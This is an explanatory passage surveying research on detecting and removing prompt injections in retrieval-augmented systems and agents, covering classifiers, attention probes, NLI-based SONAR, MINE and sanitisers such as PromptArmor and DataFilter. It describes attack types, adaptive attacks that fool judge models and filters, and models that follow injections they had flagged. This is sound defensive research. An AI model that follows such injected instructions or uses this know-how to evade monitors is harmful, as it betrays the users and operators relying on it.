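Rai's own follow-up tests suggest that the question matters less. When Rai blanked out the question, nokast-secureRAG still caught 98.7% of attacks. It flagged 3.8% of harmless pairs instead of 2.6%, a difference of about four pairs out of 342, which is within the margin of error. It flagged 8.5% of harmless pairs when given the wrong question, and it caught no attacks when the passage was blanked out. Most of the synthetic attacks were evidently recognisable from the passage alone, and Rai concludes that the question helps mainly in ambiguous cases.

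The matched cases can't show how much it helps there either. The surrounding passage differs between the two versions, so a classifier that sees only the passage can use those differences, and ProtectAI's classifier got more than half of the cases right. The gap between 54% and 75% therefore combines the effect of the question with the effect of training on this kind of data.

The training and test pairs came from the same generator and share attack templates. Only six test pairs were labelled "suspicious", and the detector identified one of them. Rai tested it only in English and not against adaptive attackers. A single check took 293 to 404 milliseconds, most of it spent writing the reason, against a target of 100 milliseconds.

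nokast-secureRAG did badly on an outside test, flagging only two (0.7%) of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, which contain false statements but no instructions. The untrained model had flagged 14.3%. Rai treats detecting such passages as outside the detector's purpose and recommends a separate check on facts.

### Page views and languages

The same web page can reach a model as HTML (its source code), Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (the structure that screen readers use) or a screenshot. Chen and colleagues made all four versions of each page and checked that the injection survived in every one. They then tested BrowseSafe-Guard and 16 other models on 9,175 pairs kept out of training. The other models worked from a written detection policy and did not receive the user's task.

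The researchers report F1, which combines precision and recall in one score out of 100. Of the models using the policy, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 in all three text views, at 91–92, but it flagged 14–15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 84–87 and flagged only 4–5% of clean pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify at least a quarter of the pages. Counting each refusal as an alarm raises its false-positive rate from 7–9% to 20–24%.

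BrowseSafe-Guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a higher F1 than the other models compared. On HTML it scored 98.3 and flagged 1.4% of clean pages. On accessibility trees and Markdown it scored about 93 and flagged 5.8% and 7.4% of clean pages, respectively. It cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, while the frontier models cost between $19 and $181. The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard somewhat, because it was trained on pages from the same collection. The collection also started from pages picked out by an existing classifier or a list of phrases, so it lacks real injections that both missed.

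The view also affected which attacks the detectors caught. On Markdown, recall fell by 14 to 16 points for three types of attack, including those that assign the model a new role, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best view and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted. That rule would presumably raise false positives too. On screenshots, GPT-5.4 nano's F1 dropped to 38, from 78 on its best text view, while a version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on images scored 93 and flagged 6.1% of clean pages.

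The pages cover dozens of languages, but English appears in 89% of the injections. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. Chen and colleagues do not report detection scores by language, so the overall results are weak evidence of how well detection works for languages with few injections, such as Hindi, which has only 18.

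### Why most alarms can be false

These false-positive rates come from tests in which half the pages contained an attack. In a real collection attacks are much rarer, and the share of alarms that are correct is:

correct share = r·p / ( r·p + f·(1 − p) )

Here p is the share of passages that contain an injection, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate.

Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the detector catches 95 of the 100 that contain an injection and flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 clean passage in 1,000.

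Users notice the error rate per question, which is higher than the rate per passage. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean passages and a question retrieves ten of them, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. At nokast-secureRAG's rate of 2.6%, the chance would be 23%. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, so a chatbot that answers from technical manuals would lose passages more often than one that answers from news stories.

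The construction of BrowseSafe++ gives some idea of how this works on real traffic. An existing classifier and a set of phrase patterns had picked out 1.09 million different pages. Chen and colleagues then had three language models each vote twice on whether a page contained a real injection, and only 5.3% of the pages got the required four votes out of six. The voting models can also be wrong, but the figure is of the same order as the 9% in the example. On the open web, attacks may be rarer than 1 in 1,000. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues found them at roughly 1 in 100,000 addresses, based on the page count that Rai cites, although it could find only injections that matched its phrases.

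The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Chen and colleagues placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent and replaced every flagged page with a notice. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. Each of those tasks depended on the page being checked, whereas a RAG system that drops one passage out of ten may still have the answer in another.

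Operators can also raise the threshold for an alarm. With a higher threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate on Markdown fell from 7.4% to 0.9%, and its F1 fell from 93.3 to 90.6.

### Signals inside the answering model

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of an answer. Researchers can record the model's internal activity at that point as a set of numbers and train a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, on recordings from prompts with and without injections. The probe then gives each new prompt a score for whether it contains an injection. This adds little computation but requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

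Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use attention. A model contains many attention heads, each of which spreads its attention over the earlier text in its own way. For each head, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, they calculate

ρ = A_instructions / ( A_instructions + A_data )

where the two A terms are the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the operator's instructions and to the data. A value near 1 means that the head draws mainly on the instructions, and a value near 0 means that it draws mainly on the data. A probe then combines the values from all the heads.

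On six open models, this probe separated prompts with injections from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. Attention Tracker, an earlier method that also measures attention, did equally well. Detectors that use only the text scored 0.921 (Prompt Guard), 0.950 (ProtectAI's classifier) and 0.985 (a language model used as a judge).

Attention Tracker did not repeat these perfect scores on a harder test. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran it on two other open models with more varied attacks, and its AUC was 0.794 on one model and 0.707 on the other.

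### Whether the model obeys

In an October 2026 paper, Gupta and Tembey mainly asked what such signals measure. A model may ignore an injection in its prompt, so a probe might be responding to the injection's presence or to its influence on the answer.

Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B each received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format, with the user's task first and the outside content below it. Another language model then judged twice whether each response had followed the injection, and a further pass settled disagreements and unclear cases. Quoting or refusing the injection did not count as following it. Qwen followed 800 of the 2,000 attacks and Gemma followed 569.

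Gupta and Tembey compared five methods:

- PIShield is a probe on the model's state at the end of the prompt. Its training separated clean prompts from injected ones.
- J-lens translates internal states into words. The researchers trained a classifier to look for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud" among those words. It also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so it can't block an answer before it begins.
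- Attention Tracker measures how far attention has moved from the user's task to the outside content.
- The role probe learned to recognise how a model represents system, user and tool text. It measures how closely the outside content resembles a system instruction.
- The exposure probe reads the model's state just before it answers. It learned from agents whose latest tool result did or did not contain an injection.

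None of them was trained on data showing which attacks had succeeded. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts, with separate values for attacks the model followed and those it did not.

| Method | Qwen, followed | Qwen, not followed | Gemma, followed | Gemma, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
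| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three methods did the reverse. This held on both models, and each gap was larger than its margin of error. On Gemma, J-lens was close to chance at detecting successful attacks, which matter most. The overall AUC doesn't show this difference. PIShield had the highest overall AUC on Gemma, at 0.935, but Attention Tracker, at 0.707, was better at detecting successful attacks.

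Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong internal sign that the model has recognised it, and is also easy for the model to reject. A subtler injection may produce a weaker sign and influence the model more. Attention Tracker measures something closer to that influence, because a model has to draw on the outside content to follow an instruction in it.

The evidence is a correlation, and the researchers warn that wording, length or type of attack could explain part of it. They replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that succeeded, all made by the same recipe. These account for 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% of those on Qwen. Since the correlation also appears on Qwen, the recipe is unlikely to explain all of it. The study covers only two models of similar size and one prompt format. The researchers also adapted several of the methods,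 so the results can't be used to rank the original methods.

BASIS supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed. Gupta and Tembey report that a probe for the presence of an injection predicted attack success poorly, with an AUC of 0.707, while a probe trained on attack outcomes reached 0.953.

Qin and colleagues use the two probes together and reject a prompt only if it seems to contain an injection and the model seems likely to follow it. They do this because rejecting every injection also blocks a lot of work that the model would have done correctly. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts, 322 of 500 attacks failed even under the weakest version of the operator's instructions, and all 500 failed under the two strongest. Ordinary detectors rejected between 86% and 100% of these failed attacks. The combined rule rejected at most 12.4%,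 and no more than 3.8% of all attacks both passed the check and succeeded. An operator who uses this rule accepts that known injections will reach the model, and has to train the second probe on that model's behaviour.

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, in a separate run, to carry out the user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the classification run. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%. Chen and colleagues counted partial and unsuccessful attempts as following, so the figures overstate how often an attacker would have succeeded. They still suggest that an operator can benefit from running the same model twice, first as a detector and then as an assistant.

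### When the text sways the judge

A language model used as a judge has untrusted text in its own prompt. Text that can mislead the assistant may also mislead the judge, for example with a claim that someone has already checked the page.

One early method, known-answer detection, uses this weakness. It gives a model the suspect text along with a secret key to repeat, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it. Qin and colleagues found that the method had an AUC of about 0.98 with Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, which injections easily divert. With three Qwen3 models it was no better than chance, because they repeated the key whether or not the text contained an injection.

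One reply to the objection is to use a fixed classifier such as BrowseSafe-Guard. It only scores text and does not take instructions, so an injection has no task to redirect. Its score can still be wrong, and an attacker can look for wording that it scores as harmless.

Another approach is to give the monitor explicit rules about what to look for and mark where the untrusted text begins and ends, as AgentWatcher's prompt does. Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on code completion with four kinds of added text aimed at the monitor. The attack success rate was between 3% and 9%, compared with 21% to 28% without it. Two automated methods, which revised the attack in response to both models' output, succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60%. Wang and colleagues credit the boundary markers for these results but say that robustness against strong adaptive attacks remains very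 difficult to achieve, and tests by more determined attackers support this.

Isolation limits what a misled model can do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the judge could only return a 0 or a 1 with an explanation, so text that fooled it could change a verdict but could not make it send an email. Some systems go further by having one model plan the actions without reading the outside content. Wang and colleagues point out that this reduces the model's exposure but makes it less useful for open-ended tasks, where the agent needs instructions from the documents it finds.

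## Checking whether each sentence fits the user's request

Some defences measure how well each piece of retrieved text fits the user's request and drop what fits badly. If a customer asks about a refund on a kettle, an instruction to recommend another shop doesn't fit the request, so such a defence could remove it without knowing how attackers write. This works only if injected text doesn't fit the request and harmless text does.

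### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if it implies that the hypothesis is true, contradicts it if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and is neutral if it gives too little information to tell. For example, "The guarantee lasts two years" entails "The guarantee lasts more than a year", contradicts "The guarantee lasts six months" and is neutral towards "The kettle is blue". The order of the sentences matters, because a guarantee that lasts more than a year may not last two.

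Researchers have trained models for this task on large collections of labelled sentence pairs. Given a new pair, a model returns three probabilities that add up to one. Like a fixed classifier, it only scores text, so an injection can't give it another task.

### How SONAR scores a sentence

In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) present SONAR, which uses an NLI model to find and remove injected sentences. They chose an NLI model because text can sway a language model used as a detector. In their test, automatically optimised text evaded such a detector 96.5% of the time. Unlike some other sanitisers, SONAR does not use a language model to rewrite the retrieved text.

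SONAR takes a trusted instruction I, which can be the user's question or the operator's prompt, and splits the retrieved text into sentences. For each sentence Sᵢ it calculates two scores:

aᵢ = p_entailment(I, Sᵢ) − p_contradiction(I, Sᵢ)

cᵢ = p_contradiction(Sᵢ, I)

The alignment score a takes the instruction as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and ranges from −1 to 1. The score c swaps the two and measures how strongly the sentence contradicts the instruction. A request is neither true nor false, so SONAR uses "entail" and "contradict" loosely. Datta and colleagues expect a plain fact to score near zero on a, because a request to summarise a report neither supports nor rules out a particular revenue figure. An order to drop the task should have a strongly negative a and a high c.

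A fixed cut-off would be unreliable because typical scores vary between documents. In a technical manual where c is usually about 0.01, a sentence with a c of 0.20 stands out, although 0.20 is low in absolute terms. SONAR therefore standardises each score within the document by subtracting the document's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With Z for this operation, the combined suspicion score is

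qᵢ = Z(cᵢ) + Z(−aᵢ)

A sentence becomes a "seed", a starting point for removal, if its q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's mean q.

Some injected instructions don't contradict the user's request, such as an order to reply in German during a translation task. SONAR therefore separately checks for command-like sentences by using the NLI model to score each sentence against statements such as "This sentence is an instruction or command". A sentence that scores 0.5 or more becomes a seed, whatever its q. If there is still no seed, SONAR uses the sentence with the highest q as the seed.

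An injection often runs over several sentences, so SONAR also checks the sentences next to each seed. It marks a neighbour whose alignment is at least half a standard deviation below the document's mean, and continues outwards until it reaches a sentence above that threshold. It then removes everything from the first marked sentence to the last, including harmless sentences in between, because Datta and colleagues consider leaving part of an injection worse than losing a sentence. Another step removes sentences that the NLI model links closely to a seed, either directly or through one sentence in between. A further rule looks for text that falsely signals that the task is finished.

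The remaining sentences go to the answering model in their original order. If SONAR has marked every sentence, it keeps the least suspicious one so that the model still has some retrieved text. This happened in fewer than 6.2% of the test prompts.

### The kettle page with invented scores

The table applies this method to the refund page from the earlier example, in the order the text appears. The customer asks how long they have to get a refund. The scores are invented, but the arithmetic follows SONAR's formulas.

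| Text on the page | Alignment (a) | Reverse contradiction (c) | Suspicion (q) | Command test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True refund period | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.2 | 0.02 |
| Receipt instruction | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.9 | 0.90 |
| Security notice | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0.30 |
| Planted command | −0.80 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 0.95 |
| False refund period | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.2 | 0.02 |
| Remark about assistants | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.7 | 0.10 |

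The mean of q is zero and its standard deviation is 2.0, so the threshold is 3.0. Only the planted command exceeds it. The receipt instruction becomes a second seed because it reads like a command, and the security notice is removed with them because it lies between the two seeds. The expansion stops there because no remaining neighbour has the alignment of about −0.28 or lower needed to join.

If the NLI model finds no close link between the seeds and the remaining sentences, the chatbot receives the true refund period, the false one and the remark about assistants. SONAR removes the planted command and two harmless pieces of text. The false refund period stays because it fits the question just as well as the true one. The command test doesn't take the request into account, so the receipt instruction would still score 0.90 if the customer had asked an assistant to carry out the return and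 the return required that step.

### How SONAR performed

Datta and colleagues ran their main test on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for language models. They used the 208 items that come with outside text and added four types of attack, each telling the model to output the same word. They counted an attack as successful if the word appeared anywhere in the answer. Earlier work often checked only the beginning of the answer, which misses cases where the model does the user's task first and then follows the injection.

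The main ablation test removed parts of SONAR to measure what each contributes. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate was at most 1.9% with the full system, compared with 66% to 87% without a defence. When SONAR removed only the seeds and left their neighbours, the rate rose to 25.5% for attacks that told the model to disregard its instructions. The command test contributed less, since no rate exceeded 2.4% without it.

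The passages in this test were short, averaging 2.2 sentences before an attack and between 3.2 and 9.6 afterwards, while a RAG system may retrieve ten passages of several paragraphs each. SONAR also removes at least one sentence from almost any passage, even a clean one. On clean text, the five answering models scored between 2.5 and 5.5 points lower, out of 100, on the user's task. Datta and colleagues give the mean loss as 4.3 points and attribute it to the missing sentence. The loss is modest given that one sentence is a large part of such a short passage, which suggests that many of these tasks did not depend on the removed sentence.

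Models sometimes performed the user's task poorly even when few attacks succeeded. With SONAR in place, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 60 to 63 points on attacked passages, compared with 86 and 90 on clean ones. Datta and colleagues say that SONAR sometimes leaves behind fragments that make a model behave as if it had already finished. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two models scored just as low on the simplest attack, which contains no such fragments.

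A second benchmark, BIPIA, places injections anywhere in emails, articles and code. With SONAR, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on emails and question answering, and 0.0% on summaries. On code tasks the rate was 15.0%, compared with 83.0% without a defence and 36.5% with the next-best defence. Datta and colleagues explain that SONAR's sentence splitting and scores suit natural language, and that it also sometimes removes too much from code. On a third benchmark, with seven kinds of injected task, attack success rates with SONAR ranged from 0.0% to 8.7%. PromptLocate, another sanitiser, did better on four of the seven, but it let through far more attacks on BIPIA, which differs from its training data.

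SONAR is fast enough for most uses. It took between 42 and 325 milliseconds per prompt, while the answering model usually needed one to seven seconds.

The researchers also tested SONAR with three attacks designed around how it works, including one that used automatic optimisation against its contradiction score. None succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. According to Datta and colleagues, an attack that lowers one score still has to get past the alignment score and the command test. They add that a determined attacker with full knowledge of the system might devise a better attack.

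Datta and colleagues found that changing the detection thresholds over a wide range made no difference to the AlpacaFarm results. They take this as a sign of robustness, because injected and harmless sentences have such different scores. But the injections in this test order the model to output one unrelated word, which is about as far from the user's request as an injection can be, so the test gives little information about instructions closer to that request.

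### Choosing evidence instead of finding attacks

SONAR looks for sentences to remove, whereas *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, November 2026) keeps the parts of the retrieved text that are most useful for the question, which should exclude the injection. *MINE* needs no training or examples of attacks.

MINE cuts the text into spans, each made up of one or more sentences with a total of at least 50 characters. An embedding model turns the question and every span into vectors. MINE then looks for the set of spans C that maximises

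MI(q, C) − α · Var(C)

MI(q, C) = −½ log(1 − s²)

where s is the cosine similarity between the question's vector and the average vector of the chosen spans. Var is the average squared distance of those spans from their own average, and α, set to 0.4, determines how much that distance counts.

The first term is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another. If we assume the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, it depends only on the similarity s. With natural logarithms, a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.14 and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.51, so spans closer to the question score higher. The variance term penalises a scattered selection. On the kettle page, the planted command would probably score worse on both terms because it concerns another shop, while the false refund period would be close to the question and to the other text about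 refunds.

Checking every possible set of spans would take too long, since 40 spans allow over a trillion combinations. MINE instead starts with equal weights for all spans and adjusts them in 20 small steps to raise the total. It keeps the five highest-weighted spans from a short document, or 40 from a long one, and puts the best first. The prompt tells the model to answer only from this evidence.

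Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions about encyclopedia articles. For a long version of the test, they had a language model expand each article to about 4,000 words without revealing the answer. The table gives the percentage results for Llama 3.1 70B. Results for the standard attacks are averaged over five types. The adaptive attacker knew the algorithm and all its settings.

| Attack and defence | Short: correct answers | Short: attack success | Long: correct answers | Long: attack success |
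|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no defence | 39.43 | 70.49 | 29.91 | 75.53 |
| Standard, MINE | 91.93 | 0.55 | 89.25 | 0.43 |
| Adaptive, no defence | 13.69 | 90.20 | 2.88 | 98.85 |
| Adaptive, MINE | 85.45 | 4.76 | 65.13 | 23.20 |

When there was no attack, MINE barely changed accuracy, which went from 92.51% to 92.22% on the short documents. A simpler method that keeps the five spans most similar to the question had an attack success rate of 7.64% against the standard attacks and gave 84.29% correct answers. Similarity to the question therefore accounts for most of the protection, but choosing spans that also resemble each other clearly helps.

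Two defences allowed fewer adaptive attacks than MINE on long documents, but both left the model with few correct answers. A trained detector stopped all the attacks, but the model answered only 23.20% of questions correctly. MELON, a defence for agents that use tools, let 8.65% of attacks succeed, and less than 1% of the model's answers were correct. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack. It has the best balance of security and accuracy among those they compared, but an operator whose assistant can send emails or make payments might not call it usable when 23% of attacks succeed.

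The long test also suits the method because it includes only questions that a single stretch of text can answer, so MINE needs to keep just one particular span among its 40. The results don't cover requests that draw on the whole document, such as summaries.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that MINE's text splitter assumes ordinary prose. Tables, code and languages with different sentence endings can produce spans too coarse to separate an injection from the text around it. They had to write a different splitter to test MINE on tool results in JSON, a format for structured data. With that splitter, the attack success rate was 0.12% on one model and 2.06% on another.

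The same experiment provides evidence about the premise. RAGDefender, a filter that groups similar passages without looking at the question, did slightly better than MINE on the tool results, with attack success rates of 0.04% and 0.99%. But on the short encyclopedia articles, 52% to 83% of attacks succeeded despite RAGDefender. Phan and colleagues explain that an injection in a compact tool result is a lone outlier, which grouping handles well.

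### Relevance filters for whole passages

A relevance filter scores each retrieved passage against the question and drops those with low scores. A retriever usually compares separate vectors for the question and the passage, but a cross-encoder, which many rerankers use, reads the two together and can pick up finer differences. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) instead has a language model try to answer from each document alone, and discards the document if the answer is "I don't know". The paper suggests that a threshold on a reranker's score could filter documents without depending on one language model's behaviour.

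Reranking gives some protection against passages written to be retrieved. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), it reduced the share of questions for which a harmful passage reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. Larger rerankers lowered it to 68–69%. With a small reranker and keyword search combined, the share was 67.3%, and 41.5% of attacks on the model still succeeded. *SilentRetrieval* recommends reranking as one layer of defence, which adds 100 to 200 milliseconds.

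In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (March 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested a relevance filter against blocker documents. The filter had GPT-5.2 rate the relevance of each retrieved passage to the question and removed passages rated below 0.5. They also showed that software can produce inconspicuous blockers without explicit instructions, which *Machine Against the RAG* had left as an open question.

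The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-5.2, which was also the answering model, failed to answer. It counts only questions that the model could answer without an attack. It also includes Prompt Guard, the injection classifier, for comparison.

| Set of questions | No filter | Relevance filter | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.3 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| MS MARCO | 68.5 | 66.7 | 71.2 |
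| HotpotQA | 94.5 | 78.5 | 83.1 |

The relevance filter helped noticeably only on HotpotQA, where more than three quarters of the attacks still succeeded. Li and colleagues explain that the attack documents are written to be relevant, so relevance can't reliably distinguish them from genuine evidence. Prompt Guard did no better because the attack documents contain no explicit instructions.

In two cases the attack succeeded slightly more often with Prompt Guard than without a filter. Li and colleagues point out that a filter applied to every retrieved passage can remove harmless evidence and keep the blocker, leaving the model less to answer from. Rerankers had mixed effects for a similar reason, since they promote whatever looks most relevant. Two rerankers reduced the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 94.5% to 70.8% and 75.4%, but raised it on Natural Questions from 76.3% to 77.8%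 and 89.8%.

### When harmful text fits and harmless text doesn't

These results support the premise for instructions to do something unrelated, which usually stand out from the question and the surrounding text. Both SONAR and MINE remove most such instructions with little downside. The premise is much weaker for text that stays on topic. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting MINE to injection, since poisoned passages change the answer to a question and are therefore necessarily on topic. Injections can also stay on topic. In the invoice example from Chang and colleagues, the instruction to report a lower total concerns exactly what the user asked about.

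Some researchers have therefore begun to treat a very good fit as suspicious too. *ShieldRAG* (2026) counts how many words a document shares with the question, adjusting for length. It removes documents below a lower limit as irrelevant, and those above an upper limit because an attacker may have stuffed them with words from the question to get them retrieved.

An upper limit can look better in tests than in use. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that the published code for PoisonedRAG copies the target question word for word at the start of every planted passage. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used passages like this. They rebuilt RAGuard, a filter that combines perplexity with similarity to the question, and ran it on PoisonedRAG's own passages with and without the copied question. The filter missed 19.1% of the passages with the question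 and 76.3% without it. The retriever still selected 93% of the shortened passages. Much of the filter's apparent success therefore came from the copied question, which real attackers need not include.

Harmless text can also seem unrelated to the user's request. In the data-recovery task from Mavali and colleagues, the agent needed a note about a corrupted log file, which the request never mentioned. To keep that note and remove the unrelated instruction next to it, a filter would have to identify how the log file relates to the lost data, and similar wording is a poor guide to that relationship.

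Filters that use NLI can remove harmless text too. Kumar and Sahaym also tested the method from *ReliabilityRAG* that uses NLI to look for contradictions between documents, and it wrongly removed 42.0% of the clean documents. *ReliabilityRAG* warns that current NLI models are trained on pairs of sentences and may have trouble with documents of several paragraphs. SONAR compares single sentences, so the 42.0% figure doesn't apply to it directly. For many other filters, the amount of harmless text removed is unknown, because 12 of the 21 evaluations in the survey did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would use in practice.

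## Removing suspect passages and keeping the rest

When a check finds suspect text, the system can reject the whole document, cut out the suspect span, or have a model rewrite the text without it. If it rejected the kettle page because of one planted comment, it would also discard the refund period the customer asked about. Sanitisers try to avoid this by removing only the injection.

### What each choice costs the user

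Rejecting a document removes the injection along with everything else. Datta and colleagues give the example of a 50-page financial report that becomes useless to the user because of one injected sentence. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, call this a denial of service, because the application can no longer do its task. The effect on the user is much the same as that of a blocker document.

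Cutting leaves the remaining words unchanged, so a reader can still compare the answer with the source. But the software has to find both ends of the injection. Cutting too little leaves fragments that can confuse the answering model, as sometimes happened with SONAR, while cutting too much removes harmless text.

In rewriting, a model writes out a new version of the text, so it may change the harmless sentences too. Rewriting a long document also takes time.

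Another drawback of silently removing an injection, as Zhong and colleagues point out, is that the user never learns the document contained an attack. Their system therefore reports the injection and removes it.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, set three goals for sanitisation. Effectiveness means removing any injected text. Efficiency means doing so quickly, for example compared with the time the answering model needs. Utility means the remaining text is still good enough for the user's task. A defence can do perfectly on one goal and be useless overall. In one test by Datta and colleagues, the attack success rate against DataSentinel was 0% because the detector refused every input, so it also scored zero on the users' tasks.

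### PromptArmor: a model points out the injection

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model, with no extra training, to check a piece of text for injections and copy out any it finds. Software then deletes the copied words from the original. Because the copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, the software looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

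They tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents that use tools, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four types of attack. Their attack success rate is stricter than most, because it counts an attacker's goal as achieved if any of the four attacks achieves it. The table gives the results in per cent for different models used as the checker.

| Model that checks the text | Clean text flagged | Injections missed | User's task done under attack | Attack success |
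|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3 | 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0.2 | 68.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.5 | 76.4 | 0.1 |

The agent completed more of the users' tasks with the three newer models than with no defence, because it could continue once the injection was gone, but it completed fewer with GPT-3.5. Shi and colleagues measured utility only under attack, but the low false-positive rates of the newer models suggest that these models would do little damage to clean text of this kind.

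GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of injections when the prompt did not define "prompt injection". Adding a definition reduced the miss rate to 15.7% but raised the share of clean text wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 11.2%.

Accuracy also depends on the model's size. Without reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, flagged 62.6% of clean text. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 75.7% of the injections. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 15.8% with reasoning and 26.6% without, and the 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning.

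A model might do well on a public benchmark because it saw the test cases in training. To check this, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each AgentDojo text and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were close enough to suggest memorisation.

### DataFilter: a model writes out the clean text

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model to do the whole job in one step. It reads the user's request and the retrieved text, and writes the text out again without the injection. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and minimised

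L = −log p( x_clean | u, x )

where u is the request, x the retrieved text and x_clean the correct cleaned version. The loss is large when the model gives the correct version a low probability.

The training data came from 19,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some text to apply it to. Wang and colleagues kept one copy of each example clean, to teach the model to leave harmless text alone. They made three more copies and inserted the instruction and text from another example into each as a simulated injection. The injection went at the start in 20% of these copies, at the end in 20% and at a random point in the rest.

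Early versions failed in two ways typical of rewriting. Sometimes the model deleted the injection and then invented a continuation, because its original training had taught it to complete text. Wang and colleagues therefore truncated or removed the harmless text in 35% of the attacked examples, so that the model learned to stop where the text stopped. In other cases the model repeated the text endlessly, which they fixed by adding a marker for the end of the cleaned text.

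Many tools return JSON, and the filter sometimes broke the syntax when it rewrote a whole JSON text. The software now takes the JSON apart, filters each key and value separately, and puts it back together.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the two strongest attacks succeeded 42.2% and 42.5% of the time without a defence, and 0.2% and 0.0% of the time with DataFilter. On InjecAgent, another test for agents, DataFilter reduced the success rates of two attacks from 34.4% and 38.6% to 2.0% and 0.0%. Wang and colleagues also tested their own version of PromptArmor, with GPT-4.1 as the checking model. Averaged over several benchmarks, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with DataFilter and 5.9% with PromptArmor, and utility fell by 1.0% and 4.1% respectively. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks in which an algorithm optimises the wording.

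### PromptLocate and CommandSans: smaller units of text

According to Wang and colleagues, PromptLocate divides the text into segments, runs a detector to find the malicious ones, and then uses inconsistencies with the surrounding text to pinpoint the injection. Its detector is DataSentinel, so its results depend on how well DataSentinel performs on the text.

CommandSans labels and removes individual tokens that belong to an instruction directed at an AI system. It should keep the receipt instruction on the kettle page, because that instruction is addressed to customers.

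### PISanitizer and Rennervate: using attention

PISanitizer, published in November 2025, gives an open model the retrieved text and tells it to follow any instructions it finds there, which is the behaviour most defences try to prevent. The model then produces a single token. PISanitizer ignores the token itself and identifies which parts of the text the model drew on to produce it.

For each token k in the text, the software calculates

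sₖ = max over layers l of (1/H) · Σₕ aₖ(l, h)

where aₖ(l, h) is the attention that the output token gives to token k in head h of layer l, and H is the number of heads in a layer. The formula averages over the heads in each layer and takes the layer with the highest average. Geng and colleagues chose the maximum because many layers carry little information about instructions, and averaging over all of them would dilute the signal.

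An injection usually consists of many tokens in a row, so the software smooths the scores, finds the peaks and merges peaks that are close together. It removes the group with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. Then it starts again with the shortened text, up to five times, in case there are several injections.

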